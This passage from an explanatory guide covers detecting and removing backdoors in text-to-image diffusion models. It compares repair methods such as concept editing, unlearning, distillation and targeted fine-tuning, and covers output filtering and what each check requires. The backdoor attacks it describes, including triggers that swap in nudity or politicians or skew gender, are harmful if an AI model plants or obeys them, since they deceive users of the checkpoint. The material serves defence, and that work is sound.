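On SDXL, average accuracy over four attacks fell to 78.5%. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the researchers tested only the two BadT2I attacks and had to replace the noise measure with one based on the latent. Accuracy was 76.7% for the one-token trigger and 85.4% for the longer one, while NaviT2I's was close to 51% on both. These experiments did not cover FLUX.2 klein or Krea 2. Some newer attacks evade several published detectors.

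### Removing the backdoor

If the user finds a backdoor, the safest response is to delete the checkpoint and use another. Repairing the model makes sense when she can't easily replace it, for example because it produces images in a style she needs.

Most methods for removing a backdoor need to know the trigger. Trying to reconstruct it from the model is called trigger inversion. *Backdoor Sentinel* lists several tools that do this, including Diff-Cleanse, TERD and PureDiffusion, but they were built for diffusion models without prompts. In those models, the trigger is a pattern in the starting noise, which a program can adjust gradually until the target appears. Trigger words are harder to search for because a program can't turn "green lawn" into "beautiful lawn" in small steps.

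#### Pruning, unlearning and distillation

Pruning, which Diff-Cleanse uses after reconstructing the trigger, removes the parts of a network that seem to serve the backdoor. Those parts often also help to generate ordinary images. *Backdoor Sentinel* cites earlier work in which pruning, editing and retraining clearly reduced image quality and only partly removed backdoors. There is little direct evidence on pruning text-to-image models.

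Unlearning trains the model to stop responding to a known trigger. One method, SAU, compares the attention patterns of prompts with and without the trigger to find where the backdoor acts. Another, SKD-CAG, uses distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher. The teacher is the backdoored model itself with the trigger left out of the prompt. In simplified form, the student learns to reduce

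$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{tr}) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2$$

where $c_{tr}$ is the embedding of the prompt with the trigger, $c$ is that of the same prompt without it, and $\theta_0$ are the frozen weights of the backdoored model. SKD-CAG also aligns the attention maps. The user doesn't need a clean model for this, which is a real advantage if no original exists. But if the trigger is "dog" and the target is a cat, there is no equivalent clean prompt that contains "dog", and simply erasing the link could leave the model unable to draw dogs.

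#### Editing the trigger away

Concept editing changes the model's weights so that the trigger no longer has an effect. Wang and colleagues tried two existing tools on 16 triggers in Stable Diffusion 1.4. ReFACT, which edits the text encoder, reduced the average attack success rate from 97% to 1% and raised the pictures' similarity to clean ones from 0.52 to 0.85. UCE, which edits the cross-attention layers, reduced the success rate to 20%, but the similarity only reached 0.53 because the model produced damaged pictures instead of the target. Wang and colleagues suspect that meaningless triggers are easier to isolate in the text encoder than in the attention layers.

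A repaired model can therefore have a low attack success rate and still be ruined for ordinary use. *Backdoor Sentinel* repeated the comparison on attacks with more varied triggers and added its own repair method. Each cell of the table gives the attack success rate, followed by the FID on ordinary prompts, measured against a clean model.

| Repair | BadT2I, one-token trigger | BadT2I, longer trigger | EvilEdit | Personalization, DreamBooth form |
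|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100%; 39.3 | 100%; 41.2 | 46.8%; 36.3 | 92.9%; 54.8 |
| ReFACT | 0.5%; 39.4 | 74.5%; 41.2 | 37.3%; 36.8 | 81.7%; 54.8 |
| UCE | 0.8%; 128.5 | 0.1%; 46.7 | 0.6%; 112.4 | 91.4%; 73.3 |
| Backdoor Sentinel | 0%; 43.5 | 0%; 46.6 | 4%; 44.4 | 2%; 35.1 |

ReFACT preserved ordinary pictures but worked well only on the one-token trigger. UCE removed three of the four backdoors but badly damaged the model in two of those cases.

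#### Fine-tuning on a triggered prompt

A user who knows the trigger can also add it to the captions of ordinary pictures and train the model on them. This weakens the backdoor in the same way that personalization wears away a "[V] dog" backdoor. The repair method in *Backdoor Sentinel* is a more careful version of this idea. It requires only one prompt that activates the backdoor, so the user doesn't have to identify the trigger word.

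A language model writes 100 longer versions of that prompt and keeps all the original words, so the trigger stays in. For each version, the backdoored model draws one picture and a reference model draws another. The training loss then has two parts:

$$\lVert \hat{\epsilon}_\theta(x_{ref,t},t,c_p) - \epsilon\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\cos\big(\hat{\epsilon}_\theta(x_{ref,t},t,c_p),\,\hat{\epsilon}_\theta(x_{poison,t},t,c_p)\big)$$

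Here $c_p$ is the triggered prompt, and $x_{ref,t}$ and $x_{poison,t}$ are noisy versions of the reference picture and the backdoored picture. The first part teaches the model to draw the reference picture. The second part pushes apart the model's predictions for the two pictures, which disrupts the path to the target. With the first part alone, the backdoors still succeeded 39% of the time on average.

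Training covers only the denoising steps where the detector found signs of a backdoor, and takes 50 training steps, or about three minutes on an A100 processor. When the researchers trained on all the denoising steps instead, they needed about 200 training steps to remove the longer BadT2I trigger, and the FID on ordinary prompts was 50.6, compared with 46.6 for the targeted version.

The repair worsened FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, by 4 to 8 points for both BadT2I backdoors and EvilEdit. FID improved only for the DreamBooth attack, which had damaged the model so badly that the repair also restored some of its ordinary ability. The paper describes the loss of quality as mild, and the average FID even improves slightly, from 42.9 to 42.4, but that average is misleading because the improvement comes entirely from the DreamBooth result.

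The reference model must generate normal images from the flagged prompt, but it doesn't have to be the same kind of model as the one being repaired. The researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the reference when they repaired SDXL.

This kind of repair fixes only the backdoor that someone has found. If the publisher planted a second one with a different trigger, the user would have to detect it separately before removing it.

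### Filtering the pictures

Filtering the generated images is the last chance to catch unwanted content. Stable Diffusion 1.x comes with a filter that blanks out images it classifies as sexual, and users can add a separate detector such as NudeNet. Filtering works even if the user doesn't know the trigger, and wherever the backdoor is hidden, including in a model's loading code. The filter should come from someone other than the checkpoint's publisher, who could have altered or disabled a bundled one.

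These filters also make mistakes. A strict one may reject harmless beach scenes, while a lenient one may let some nudity through. For a pet-portrait website, checking for what should be there may be more useful. The site could use a vision model to check whether each picture shows a dog and hold back any that don't. That would catch images where a politician replaces the dog, and probably images of a naked person if the check also covers unexpected people.

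A political slant is much harder to filter, because no single picture breaks a rule. For example, Naseh and colleagues used a backdoor to make most of the professors in a model's pictures women. To catch it, a filter would have to count the women across many pictures and compare their share with a clean model's.

### What each check requires

A user who fine-tunes an open model has the whole checkpoint on their computer, so they can use methods that a customer of an online service can't. But they don't know the trigger, and often don't have a clean copy of the original model. They may also not have enough memory to repair a large model, which takes more than generating images.

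| Check | What the user has to know | What the user has to own or have access to |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary comparison | Which base the model comes from | A clean copy of the base's dictionary and its vectors |
| Weight comparison | Which base the model comes from | Clean copies of all the parts she wants to compare |
| T2IShield | A prompt with the trigger in it, and examples of known backdoors for the classifier | The model's attention maps |
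| UFID | A prompt with the trigger in it, and a few clean prompts | A way to run the model several times per prompt |
| Backdoor Sentinel's detector | A prompt with the trigger in it, and about 500 clean prompts | The noise predictions from each step |
| Concept editing, unlearning or distillation | The trigger itself | The weights and a processor that can edit or train them |
| Backdoor Sentinel's repair | One prompt that sets off the backdoor | The weights, a reference model and a processor that can train them |
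| Output filter | What kind of content is unacceptable | A classifier from a source she trusts |
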